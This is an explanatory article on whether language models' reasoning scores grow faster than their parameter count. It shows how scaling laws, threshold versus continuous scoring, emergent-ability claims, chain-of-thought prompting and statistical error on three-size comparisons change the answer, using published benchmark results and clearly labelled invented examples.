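# Does reasoning ability rise faster than model size? How the choice of metric and scale changes the answer

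## What would it mean for reasoning ability to rise faster than model size?

A large language model is a program that predicts text. It reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next token. It computes these probabilities from the preceding text using a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training automatically adjusts the parameters, over billions or trillions of tokens, to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. A model's size, written N, is its number of parameters.

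Developers have built larger and larger models, mainly because larger models predict text better. Some of these models also turned out to be much better at arithmetic, logic or programming than smaller models' scores had suggested. Some people therefore say that reasoning ability rises "superlinearly" with size. They can mean quite different things by this, and the claim can be true of a set of scores under one meaning but false under another.

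### Size, compute and loss

When developers build a bigger model, they also increase its training data and training compute. Training data, D, is the number of tokens the model processes in training. Training compute, C, is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) that training takes. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates about six operations per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND. By that rule, training a model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^20 operations.

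Researchers usually measure how well a model predicts text by its loss. For each token, the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty is 0 if that probability was 1, 0.69 if it was one half, and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The loss is the average of these penalties, so lower is better.

Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that, when data are plentiful, loss falls as a power law in size:

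L(N) = (K / N)^0.076, where K is about 8.8 × 10^13

The constant K depends on the vocabulary and has no deeper meaning. The exponent determines how quickly loss falls as the model grows, and it is small. Doubling the size multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, a 5% cut. A tenfold increase cuts it by 16%. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) shows that halving a loss that follows a power law with exponent α requires increasing the resource by a factor of 2^(1/α). With an exponent of 0.076, that is roughly 9,000 times as many parameters.

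Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a fuller formula to more than 400 models:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, since nobody can know for certain which word a writer will choose next. The middle term is the loss added by having only N parameters, and the last is the loss added by limited training. Adding parameters shrinks only the middle term. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this in practice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, with the same compute as the older Gopher, which has 280 billion. Chinchilla was trained on about four times as much data, and it beat Gopher across a wide range of tests. Comparing two models therefore shows the effect of size only if their training was otherwise alike, and the answer may change if scale is measured by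 data, compute or loss instead of parameters.

These formulas have limits. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the power law as a local empirical model, whose slope can differ between experimental regimes. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues on training runs larger than those used to fit it, and the predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. Still, loss broadly improves smoothly with diminishing returns, so by that measure performance does not rise faster than model size in these results. But loss is an average over all kinds of text, much of which takes little reasoning to predict, so reasoning scores could follow a different course.

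### What counts as reasoning

Here, a functional reasoning task is one where the model must work something out and the marker checks whether the result is right or works. Examples are a sum, a step in a proof, or a program. The word "functional" has two separate origins in this field.

*Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) draws a distinction from cognitive science between formal linguistic competence, which is getting the language itself right, and functional linguistic competence, which is using language to do things in the world. Making a verb agree with its subject across a long intervening phrase takes formal competence, while working out what follows from the sentence takes functional competence. Despite its name, "formal reasoning" (logic, mathematics, computational thinking) falls under functional competence, along with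 world knowledge, keeping track of a situation, and social reasoning.

They based the split largely on neurological evidence. The brain areas that respond when people read or listen to sentences do not respond when the same people do arithmetic or work through computer code, and some patients who have lost nearly all language can still do arithmetic and play chess. They also argued that formal competence improves drastically with more training data, while functional competence improves less consistently with scale. Their assessment covered models up to early 2024, and applied more to models trained only to predict text than to those with extra training for particular skills.

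The other history comes from programming. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, marked programs by functional correctness, meaning that a program counts as correct if it passes a set of tests when run. They wrote 164 problems, with an average of 7.7 tests each. Comparing a program with a reference solution works less well, because many different programs do the same job, and Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often resembled the reference more closely than right ones did. Functional correctness is therefore a way of marking, whereas functional competence is a kind of ability, which a multiple-choice question about everyday physics can test without running any code.

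If formal and functional competence grow at different rates, an average over all language tasks could hide changes in reasoning. In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) compared the two competences in six Pythia models with nominal sizes from 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters. He concluded that formal competence levels off first. In the largest model, the grammar score was 0.824 and the combined score for functional competence was 0.757.

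The evidence for that conclusion is thin, because the ordering depends heavily on which tests go into the functional score. That score averages three probes. Every model got 100% on one of them (spotting absurd statements), and scores on another (keeping track of a situation) rose and fell as models got larger. At one billion parameters, the three probes average 0.806, exactly the same as the grammar score. Without the absurd-statements probe, the largest model's functional average drops to about 0.64, far below its grammar score.

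Studies that follow models through training give the idea firmer support. In *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations*, Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier (2026) tested a seven-billion-parameter model at ten points in its training. Its grasp of grammar appeared at around 10 billion tokens, while its scores on school mathematics and common-sense questions kept improving long afterwards. *From Language to Cognition* (2025), which covers eight model sizes, likewise reports that functional competence keeps developing throughout training. These findings are about the order in which a model learns things, which is related to, but different from, how much it improves when made larger.

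Gains outside grammar need not be gains in reasoning, either. In *Towards Fundamental Language Models*, Collado-Montañez, Ureña-López and Montejo-Ráez (2025) tested 23 models with 135 million to 32 billion parameters. Recall of memorised facts rose about twice as steeply with the logarithm of size as language skill did. A model with nine billion parameters scored best on questions that came with a passage containing the answer, where memory helps less.

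### Three meanings of "superlinear"

Taken literally, the claim means that ability is superlinear in size, so doubling a model's size more than doubles its measured ability. If ability grows as N^p, where N is model size, p must be greater than 1. The programming results of Chen and colleagues fall far short of this. Their 300-million-parameter model solved 13.2% of the problems at the first attempt and their 12-billion-parameter model solved 28.8%, so a fortyfold increase in size multiplied the score by only 2.2.

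This test works poorly for percentages. A score above 50% cannot double, however much the model improves, while a score of 1% triples if the model solves two more problems in a hundred. The test makes more sense for quantities without an upper limit. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) applies it to the size of the problems that a model can handle. In the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family, the chance of a correct answer falls exponentially as problems get bigger, and doubling the parameters stretches that decline over a range of problem sizes 2^0.69, or about 1.61, times as wide. The size of the problems a model can handle therefore grows with its parameter count, but sublinearly.

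A weaker claim is that ability accelerates on a log scale, meaning that each tenfold increase in size adds more points to the score than the one before. Researchers usually plot scores against the logarithm of size, where this acceleration appears as a curve that bends upward. If a score grows with size N as N^p, each tenfold increase adds 10^p times as many points as the one before. The curve therefore bends upward for any p above zero, even though growth is superlinear only when p is above 1.

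People also call a result superlinear when the largest model beats the forecast that they made from the smaller ones. This is partly a claim about the forecast. Some invented scores show how the three claims come apart:

| Model size (parameters) | Problems solved, out of 100 | Gain over the previous size | Forecast, if the previous gain repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 5 | – | – |
| 10 billion | 10 | 5 | – |
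| 100 billion | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| 1 trillion | 40 | 20 | 30 |

Each tenfold increase in parameters adds more solved problems than the last, so the scores accelerate when plotted against the log of model size. The largest model also beats the extrapolation, solving 40 problems against a forecast of 30. But the scores are far from superlinear in size. A thousandfold increase in parameters brings an eightfold increase in problems solved, and each doubling of size multiplies the score by only about 1.23. If scores were proportional to size, the second model would have solved 50 problems.

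The surprise in the last row also depends on the forecaster. Someone who noticed that the score doubles at every step, instead of assuming that the last gain would repeat, would have correctly predicted 40. Zhao and Ren point out that even with the right kind of curve, an error in the estimated slope affects the forecast more as the logarithmic distance between the fitted models and the forecast model grows.

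Some surprising results are noise. On Saldaña Ulloa's situation-tracking probe, the Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters scored 0.333, 0.425 and 0.717. Taken alone, these scores would suggest a striking acceleration, but the model with a billion parameters scored 0.725, and the largest fell back to 0.583.

### Threshold and continuous metrics

All of this takes the score as given, but the score depends on how answers are marked. A threshold metric gives each answer full credit or none. Exact match, for example, requires every character to be correct, so a ten-digit sum with one wrong digit scores zero. Functional correctness is also a threshold metric, because a program that fails a single test gets no credit. The percentage score over a whole benchmark can look gradual, even though each answer contributes only a one or a zero.

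A continuous metric changes gradually with the model's probabilities or errors. Examples include the share of digits that are right and the probability the model gave to the correct answer. Another is the Brier score, which squares the gap between the model's probabilities and the actual outcome. It improves when the model's confidence in the right answer rises from 10% to 40%, even if the model still gives a wrong answer a higher probability.

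The same answers can be scored in both ways. Chen and colleagues describe APPS, a set of harder programming problems whose makers reported both the percentage of problems with a fully correct program and the percentage of individual tests passed. A program that passes seven out of eight tests gets 0% on the first measure and 87.5% on the second. The makers added the second because scores on the first were so low. Neither measure is clearly better. A program that passes most of its tests may still be useless, but a threshold metric like the first can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump, especially when a task has many steps that must all be right.

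## Where did the claim of sudden gains at large size come from?

Much of the early evidence came from simple arithmetic. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, a family of eight language models, the largest with 175 billion parameters. The paper reports results on 2,000 random problems of each type, such as two-digit addition. Each prompt contained some solved problems followed by a new one, a method called few-shot prompting, and only an exactly correct answer earned credit. The second-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, solved about half of the two-digit addition and subtraction problems and fewer than 10% of each harder type. The largest scored 100% on two-digit addition, 80.2% on three-digit addition and 94.2% on three-digit subtraction.

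Memorization does not explain these scores. A search of the training data found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions, and many wrong answers came from slips such as failing to carry a 1. But OpenAI had no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so nobody could see whether the scores rose suddenly or steadily between those sizes. The same models improved smoothly with size on most of the word-unscrambling puzzles in the paper.

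### Emergent abilities

Two years later, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The score stays near chance until the model reaches some size, then rises well above chance. They concluded that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted the ability. This definition does not require ability to grow faster than size.

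It also sets a low bar for having an ability. A random guess at a three-digit sum is almost never right, so any visible score counts as above chance. Wei and colleagues therefore said that three-digit addition and subtraction first appeared in the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3, which got fewer than one in ten right. They said that four- and five-digit addition and subtraction first appeared in the 175-billion-parameter model, which scored about 25% on four-digit problems and 10% on five-digit ones.

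Their best-known case is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, where guessing earns 25%. Models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while Chinchilla (70 billion), GPT-3 (175 billion) and Gopher (280 billion) did much better. The next-largest Chinchilla and Gopher models in the comparison each had 7 billion parameters, so here too the apparent jump spans a large gap in size, tenfold for Chinchilla and fortyfold for Gopher.

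MMLU is also weak evidence about reasoning. Between those sizes, scores rose most in the humanities and social sciences and least in science and mathematics. Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern when they sorted 210 tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests from many researchers. Analogical reasoning had one of the highest shares of emergent tasks, but arithmetic and mathematics had a relatively low share, and logical reasoning did not stand out. On many of the tasks involving code or several steps, no model beat chance.

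The Word in Context test is better evidence of unpredictability, because a forecast about it turned out wrong. The test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla scored no better than chance even at their largest sizes. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design, which processes text only from left to right, was the cause, and they proposed building a model of similar size that processes text in both directions. Google's PaLM kept the left-to-right design and scored above chance at 540 billion parameters.

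### Writing out the steps

Some of the largest gains came from changing the prompt. In chain-of-thought prompting, the solved examples in the prompt include intermediate steps as well as answers, and the model then writes its own steps before answering. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics word problems. It lowered the score of a GPT model with about 6.7 billion parameters from 4.0% to 2.4%, but raised the 175-billion-parameter model's score from 15.6% to 46.9%. The smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps. Replacing the steps with a row of dots, which also gives the model extra computation, did not help, so the content of the steps mattered.

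Wei, Wang and colleagues concluded that the method helps only from about 100 billion parameters. Their own results suggest that this threshold is approximate. The method raised the score from 5.7% to 8.2% at 68 billion parameters in Google's LaMDA family, and from 9.6% to 29.9% at 62 billion in the PaLM family.

With chain-of-thought prompting, PaLM scored 4.1% at 8 billion parameters, 29.9% at 62 billion and 56.9% at 540 billion. Both steps work out to about 29 points for each tenfold increase in size, so over this range the scores rose in a straight line against the logarithm of size. A similar rise looks sudden in the GPT family because this test included no GPT model between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters.

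Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, had already found a threshold at a far smaller size. They gave models with 2 million to 1 billion parameters extra training on 100,000 addition problems with up to eight digits. Some models learned to give the sum directly, and others learned to write out the working first in a "scratchpad". For 29 + 57, for example, a model would add 9 and 7, write 6, carry 1, then add 2, 5 and 1. Models without the scratchpad failed at every size, but those with it solved the problems above a critical size, which Wei and colleagues put at about 40 million parameters.

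Nye and colleagues attributed the benefit of writing out steps to how these models compute. A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, however hard the problem is. If it must answer at once, the whole calculation has to fit into that amount. Writing the steps spreads the calculation over many tokens and lets the model record the carried digits.

### Is there a fixed threshold?

These are some of the sizes that Wei and colleagues listed:

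| Ability | Model family | Parameters | Training compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition with a scratchpad, after extra training | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10^19 |
| Recognising toxic comments | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 1.3 × 10^22 |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Gaining from chain-of-thought on word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10^23 |
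| MMLU (30 of the 57 subjects) | Chinchilla | 70 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

The largest size in the table is 13,500 times the smallest, so there is no single size at which models become able to reason. That might be expected when the tasks are so different, but the sizes also vary widely for addition, where the skill is nearly the same. A 40-million-parameter model could benefit from a scratchpad on eight-digit sums, while a model over 4,000 times larger got only about a tenth of five-digit problems right. The small model had special training and the large one had only a prompt, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, but it does show that the threshold depends on training and prompting as well as on the task.

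Wei and colleagues themselves noted that PaLM, with 62 billion parameters, beat chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where the larger LaMDA (137 billion) and GPT-3 (175 billion) had stayed near chance. They suggested better training data as one possible reason. Training models to follow instructions at first seemed to help only those with at least 68 billion parameters, but another team soon got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different design.

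### Programs improved more steadily

The early programming results show fewer jumps, even though a program gets credit only if it passes all its tests. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) tested models with 244 million to 137 billion parameters on short Python problems that a beginner should be able to solve. Each model wrote 80 programs for each of 500 problems. The share of problems with at least one working program rose linearly with the logarithm of model size, to about 60% for the largest model. The share of all programs that worked also rose, but less predictably.

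Austin and colleagues gave exact figures for three sizes on a subset of 100 problems:

| Parameters | Problems solved at least once in 80 attempts | Share of all programs that worked |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 35% | 4.5% |
| 68 billion | 48% | 8.0% |
| 137 billion | 63% | 20.8% |

In the last step, the model's size doubles and the share of working programs rises by a factor of 2.6, which, taken literally, is superlinear growth. On hand-corrected versions of the same problems, the share rose by a factor of nearly 2.5, from 13.0% to 31.9%. However, this is a single step measured on 100 problems, and the choice of examples in the prompt changed the study's scores a great deal. The previous step was far from superlinear, as 8.5 times the parameters gave only 1.8 times the share of working programs.

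The other column, for the same programs, grew by a factor of only 1.3 over the last step. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 55% chance of solving a problem at least once in 80 attempts. Counting problems this way therefore gives a small model credit for solutions it rarely finds, so a larger model gains less by finding them reliably.

Chen and colleagues tested more sizes. Their Codex models, which they trained further on public Python code, scored as follows on the 164 handwritten problems:

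| Parameters | Solved in one attempt | Points gained per tenfold increase in size | Solved in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million | 2.0% | – | 8.6% |
| 25 million | 3.2% | 3.8 | 12.9% |
| 42 million | 5.1% | 8.2 | 15.6% |
| 85 million | 8.2% | 10.3 | 22.4% |
| 300 million | 13.2% | 9.0 | 36.3% |
| 679 million | 16.2% | 8.6 | 41.0% |
| 2.5 billion | 21.4% | 9.1 | 59.5% |
| 12 billion | 28.8% | 10.9 | 72.3% |

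The third column divides each gain in the one-attempt score by the number of tenfold increases in size that produced it. The gains accelerated among the smallest models, then stayed between about 9 and 11 points per tenfold increase up to 12 billion parameters. The score did not grow by a larger factor than the model on any of these steps. Chen and colleagues described the curve as a smooth sigmoid in the logarithm of size, an S-shape that bends upward near 0% and flattens towards 100%.

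Training data mattered at least as much as size. A 12-billion-parameter GPT model without the extra training on code solved none of the problems. GPT-Neo, a general model with some code in its training data, needed 2.7 billion parameters to roughly match the 85-million-parameter Codex.

### Did the scoring hide earlier progress?

Wei and colleagues suspected that some jumps came from all-or-nothing marking, which can hide partial progress. In the chain-of-thought study, Wei, Wang and colleagues found errors that fit this suspicion. They read 50 wrong solutions by the largest LaMDA model and judged 46% almost correct, with one missing step or a minor mistake such as an arithmetic error.

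Wei and colleagues measured the loss on the correct answers for six BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA models had shown emergence. Among models with up to about 27 billion parameters, scores stayed near chance but the loss kept improving with size, so the models were getting better in a way the scores did not show. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) had described something similar in the GPT-3 family, using a question about the first two US presidents. The smallest models gave the right names almost no probability, larger ones favoured George Washington for both, and only the largest got both right. The loss on the correct answer improved smoothly throughout.

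Wei and colleagues nevertheless called harsh scoring "at best an incomplete explanation", mainly because many multiple-choice tasks also show jumps. In those tasks the model only has to pick an option, so it cannot spoil a long answer with one slip. Three tasks with written answers still showed jumps under measures that give partial credit. Wei and colleagues also pointed out that a jump in correct final answers does not explain why the quality of the intermediate steps suddenly improves.

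The multiple-choice argument is weaker than it looks, because picking an option is also all-or-nothing. The model gets no credit until the right option becomes the most probable, however much its probability has already risen. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues later argued that such scoring produces most reported jumps. The loss curves are stronger evidence. On the three tasks with written answers that Wei and colleagues examined this way, the loss began to fall faster at about the size where the score began to rise sharply, which is one reason later researchers looked for thresholds in the loss. Wei and colleagues admitted that their analysis could not explain the jumps or predict where the next one would occur.

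### What small models can do now

Many of the old size thresholds no longer hold. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports scores of 98.5% to 100% on simple addition for three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, none of which had extra training in arithmetic.

The change is larger still for word problems. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) covers a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 59.6% on GSM8K with chain-of-thought prompting, slightly more than the 56.9% that PaLM, a model 900 times larger, scored in 2022. The smallest Qwen3 model also scored 52.8% on MMLU, about twice the score for guessing. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 67.0% on the programming problems of Austin and colleagues, whose own 137-billion-parameter model had reached about 60% with 80 attempts at each problem.

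Small models can still have large training runs. Alibaba trained the Qwen3 models on roughly 35 trillion tokens, including textbooks, solutions and code that earlier models had written. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, training the smallest model took about 1.3 × 10^23 operations, as much as the 68-billion-parameter LaMDA model in the table of thresholds. Heavy training on mathematics may also help more with familiar kinds of test question than with general reasoning.

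Some model families still show a threshold. In Alibaba's tests, Google's Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters scored 26.3% on MMLU and 2.2% on GSM8K, while the 4-billion-parameter version scored 59.5% and 44.0%. The smallest Qwen3 model already has these abilities, so the jump between 1 and 4 billion parameters in Gemma 3 is not a general threshold.

In later models, reasoning before answering helps even at small sizes. On a corrected version of MMLU, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) lists 66.5% for a 2-billion-parameter model that answers directly and 76.9% for a version that reasons first.

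Addition is solved only for short numbers. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested large commercial models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and most already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy did not decline with longer numbers when it could run code. Without code, most errors came from misaligning digits or carrying them wrongly. GPT-3 also often failed to carry in 2020.

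## What can a comparison of consecutive model sizes show?

A common way to look for a jump is to compare the gain from one model size to the next with the gain from the step before. This requires at least three models from one family, trained as similarly as possible. If scores accelerate on a log scale, the second gain will be larger than the first, after adjusting for how far apart the sizes are.

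### Projecting from two sizes to a third

Call the three sizes N1, N2 and N3, and the scores S1, S2 and S3. The method draws a straight line through the two smaller models' scores, plotted against the logarithm of size, and extends it to the largest model:

Projected score = S2 + r × (S2 − S1), where r = log(N3/N2) / log(N2/N1)

The factor r corrects for unequal steps and equals 1 if both steps multiply model size by the same amount. The excess is the largest model's actual score minus its projected score.

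Suppose three models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters score 10%, 16% and 40%. The first step multiplies the size by 7.75 and the second by 8.71, so r is about 1.06. The projection for the largest model is 22.3%, and the excess is 17.7 points.

If those scores were exact, they would show acceleration. The score would still grow much more slowly than model size, since the last step multiplies the score by 2.5 and the size by 8.7. The scores also wouldn't show a sudden jump, because a gentle upward curve can pass through the same three points.

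PaLM came in the same three sizes. Its word-problem scores with chain-of-thought prompting lie almost exactly on a straight line, so its excess is close to zero.

### How uncertain is the excess?

A different set of test questions would have given somewhat different scores. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger pool. If each answer is marked right or wrong, a score s on n questions has a standard error of √(s(1 − s)/n). With 100 questions, the standard errors in the invented example are 3.0, 3.7 and 4.9 points.

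The excess combines all three scores. Written out, it is S3 − (1 + r) × S2 + r × S1. If the three errors are independent, its standard error follows from

SE² = SE3² + (1 + r)² × SE2² + r² × SE1²

which comes to about 9.5 points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from about −1 to +36 points. The scores hint at a jump but don't establish one.

Over 60% of that variance comes from the middle model, because its score affects both the starting point and the slope of the projection. If it misses a few questions by chance, the projection falls and the largest model's score looks more surprising than it should.

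Adding questions reduces the standard error, but slowly. With 1,000 questions it would be 3.0 points, and the same scores would leave little doubt. A standard error of 2.5 points, small enough to detect an excess of about 5 points, would require nearly 1,500 questions.

Using the same questions for every model usually helps too. The same questions tend to be hard for different models, so part of the error cancels when one score is subtracted from another. If the question-by-question results of each pair of models in the example had a correlation of 0.3, the standard error would fall to 8.0 points, and the excess would just pass the usual test. A table of overall percentages doesn't include these correlations, so a reader needs each model's result on each question.

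Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes error due to the choice of questions from error due to a model answering the same question differently each time. On the 164 programming problems of Chen and colleagues, two models scoring near 50% must differ by about 11 points to pass the usual significance test. Comparing their results question by question lowers this threshold to about 8 points, and also averaging many answers to each question lowers it to between 2 and 4. A three-size projection needs even more precision because it compares two differences.

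The simple formula can also understate the standard error. In MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, each problem appears in several languages, so 2,500 questions contain only 250 separate problems. Miller found that accounting for this repetition almost doubled the standard error, from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

These calculations don't account for differences in how well the models were trained. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 million to 268 million parameters under many settings of hyperparameters, which are choices made before training, such as the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Only 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million, so small models are easier to train badly. In the invented example, poor training that lowered the middle model's score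 by 4 points would add about 8 points to the excess. Poor training of the smallest model would make the line steeper and could hide a real acceleration. The models usually compared are much larger and probably less sensitive to these choices, but their developers rarely train each size more than once.

Reporting only selected tasks makes the problem worse. Among 200 tasks with no real jumps, the largest model should beat its projection by two standard errors or more on about five by chance. If a paper reports only those five, they will look like strong evidence of real jumps.

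### Why ratios of gains mislead

Some comparisons divide the second gain by the first instead of using the excess. In the invented example, the gains are 6 and 24 points, a ratio of 4. But the first gain has a standard error of 4.7 points, so the true gain might be close to zero, where even a small change in it would change the ratio a lot. The ratio would be 14 if the middle model had solved 12 problems instead of 16, and 2 if it had solved 20.

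Ratios can also mislead when the size steps are unequal. *Where Larger Models Excel* (Lin and Huang, 2026) tested two pairs of models on mathematics, science and programming. Going from 20 to 120 billion parameters in OpenAI's GPT-OSS family raised the average score by 7.4 points, while going from 8 to 32 billion in Qwen3 raised it by 6.4. But GPT-OSS grew by a factor of 6 and Qwen3 by a factor of 4. For each tenfold increase in size, GPT-OSS gained about 9.5 points and Qwen3 about 10.7. Neither result can show acceleration, because each family was tested at only two sizes.

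When the scores themselves are divided, a low starting score inflates the ratio, as already described. On multiple-choice tests, guessing shrinks it. Suppose a model answers some questions correctly without guessing and picks at random from four options on the rest. If its score rises by a third, from 30% to 40%, the share it answers without guessing triples, from about 7% to 20%.

A model that already scores near the maximum has few points left to gain. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) shows this with repeated answers instead of model size. Taking the most common of eight answers raised accuracy by 3.5 points on average in four models with reasoning switched off, but by only 1.1 points in four with it switched on, which had started at about 95% to 96%. Both groups gained 25% of the points still available to them.

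Log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, partly correct for floors and ceilings. On this scale, going from 90% to 95% is as large a gain as going from 50% to 68%. If log-odds rise steadily with the logarithm of size, the percentage score follows an S-shaped curve. In the invented example, a straight line in log-odds projects about 25% for the largest model instead of 22%, so the excess over the projection shrinks to 15 points.

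Log-odds exaggerate small errors in scores near zero, and they still need a separate correction for guessing. They also can't undo the effect of exact-match scoring, which can make ratios rise and then fall even if the underlying skill improves steadily.

### Slowing gains in two recent families

*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) offers a larger set of real results, from 101 models tested on 44 kinds of problem. A program generates the problems and checks the answers. The problems are new for each test, so models can't have memorised the answers. The Easy suite includes arithmetic and sorting, the Medium suite has number sequences, and the Hard suite has puzzles such as Sudoku and the Tower of Hanoi. The overall score is the average of the three suite scores.

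These are the overall scores for three sizes from each of two Alibaba families, with the gains adjusted for the size of each step:

| Family and sizes (billions of parameters) | Scores | Points gained per tenfold increase in size | Log-odds gained per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3: 0.6, 1.7, 32 | 28.21%, 45.75%, 68.07% | 38.8, then 17.5 | 1.69, then 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5: 0.5, 7, 72 | 9.42%, 36.12%, 53.36% | 23.3, then 17.0 | 1.48, then 0.70 |

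Qwen3's gain per tenfold increase in size falls by more than half from the first step to the second. The raw gain rises from 17.5 to 22.3 points, but the first step multiplies the size by less than 3 and the second by almost 19. Srivastava and colleagues also describe diminishing returns to size. Both families slow down in log-odds too, so the ceiling at 100% can't fully explain the slowdown.

A line through the scores of the two smaller Qwen3 models projects 95% at 32 billion parameters, 27 points more than the 32-billion-parameter model scored. For Qwen2.5, the shortfall is about 6 points. The published scores are averages over three rounds of evaluation, so the spread between rounds gives a rough estimate of the error. The Qwen3 shortfall is nearly three standard errors, and the Qwen2.5 shortfall is slightly less than two. The Qwen2.5 shortfall is clearer in log-odds, where it is more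 than three standard errors.

Distillation may explain part of the Qwen3 result. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, Alibaba trained the models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to imitate the answers and output probabilities of larger models, including the 32-billion-parameter model. If this raised the smaller models' scores, it also reduced the apparent benefit of moving up to 32 billion parameters.

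Comparing other sizes from the same family can show a jump instead of a slowdown. Qwen3's overall score rises by only 1.2 points between 4 and 8 billion parameters, but by 6.5 between 8 and 14 billion, a proportionally smaller increase in size. From 14 to 32 billion it rises by 1.8. Someone who saw only the models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters might report a breakthrough at 14 billion. The jump exceeds the earlier trend by about 5.6 points, just under two standard errors, and formatting may explain some of the difference. The 14-billion-parameter model used a required answer format on 99% of Easy problems, compared with 92% for the 8-billion model and 93% for the 32-billion model.

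### When points and log-odds disagree

On the Hard suite alone, whether the Qwen2.5 family's gains grow or shrink with model size depends on the metric. The models with 0.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters scored 1.21%, 16.42% and 33.37%. Between the first step in size and the second, the gain per tenfold increase in parameters rises from 13.3 to 16.7 percentage points but falls from 2.4 to 0.9 in log-odds.

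The largest model scored slightly above the 30% that a straight line in percentage points projects, but less than half of the about 70% that a straight line in log-odds projects.

The smallest model's score is very uncertain, since the spread between rounds was larger than the score. Changing it by one standard error in either direction puts the first log-odds gain between 1.9 and 3.5, still well above the second. So the slowdown in log-odds is fairly certain, but the acceleration in points is too small to distinguish from noise.

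The right scale depends on the question. Percentage points show how many more problems a user can expect a larger model to solve. Log-odds are better for testing whether progress is faster than an ordinary S-shaped curve would produce. Acceleration in percentage points at low scores is weak evidence of anything unusual, because every S-shaped curve accelerates at first.

The family has four other sizes, which show how much depends on the choice of three:

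| Step (billions of parameters) | Hard suite scores | Points per tenfold increase | Log-odds per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 1.21% to 3.18% | 4.1 | 2.1 |
| 1.5 to 3 | 3.18% to 8.12% | 16.4 | 3.3 |
| 3 to 7 | 8.12% to 16.42% | 22.6 | 2.2 |
| 7 to 14 | 16.42% to 22.58% | 20.5 | 1.3 |
| 14 to 32 | 22.58% to 26.33% | 10.4 | 0.6 |
| 32 to 72 | 26.33% to 33.37% | 20.0 | 1.0 |

Of the five sets of three neighbouring sizes, three show acceleration and two show a slowdown when gains are measured in points. None of the five differs from its straight-line projection by more than about 1.4 standard errors. The log-odds column is more informative when taken as a whole, because the three gains above 7 billion parameters are all smaller than the three below it.

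Two measures from BIG-Bench summarise these differences in score between consecutive model sizes. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) gives the formulas. Both start with the range, which is the highest score minus the lowest, made negative if the lowest score comes from the larger of the two models. "Linearity" divides the range by the square root of the average squared difference between neighbouring sizes. "Breakthroughness" replaces the average with the median, which a single large jump hardly affects.

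If five invented scores rise evenly from 10% to 40%, linearity and breakthroughness both equal 4. If the scores are 10%, 11%, 12%, 13% and 40%, linearity falls to 2.2 and breakthroughness rises to 30. With three model sizes, there are only two differences between consecutive scores, so the median equals the average and the two measures are always identical. Neither formula adjusts for unequal steps in model size. For the seven Qwen2.5 models on the Hard suite, linearity is 5.6 out of a possible 6 and breakthroughness is 5.8, which suggests a fairly even rise in points.

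### Does one gain predict the next?

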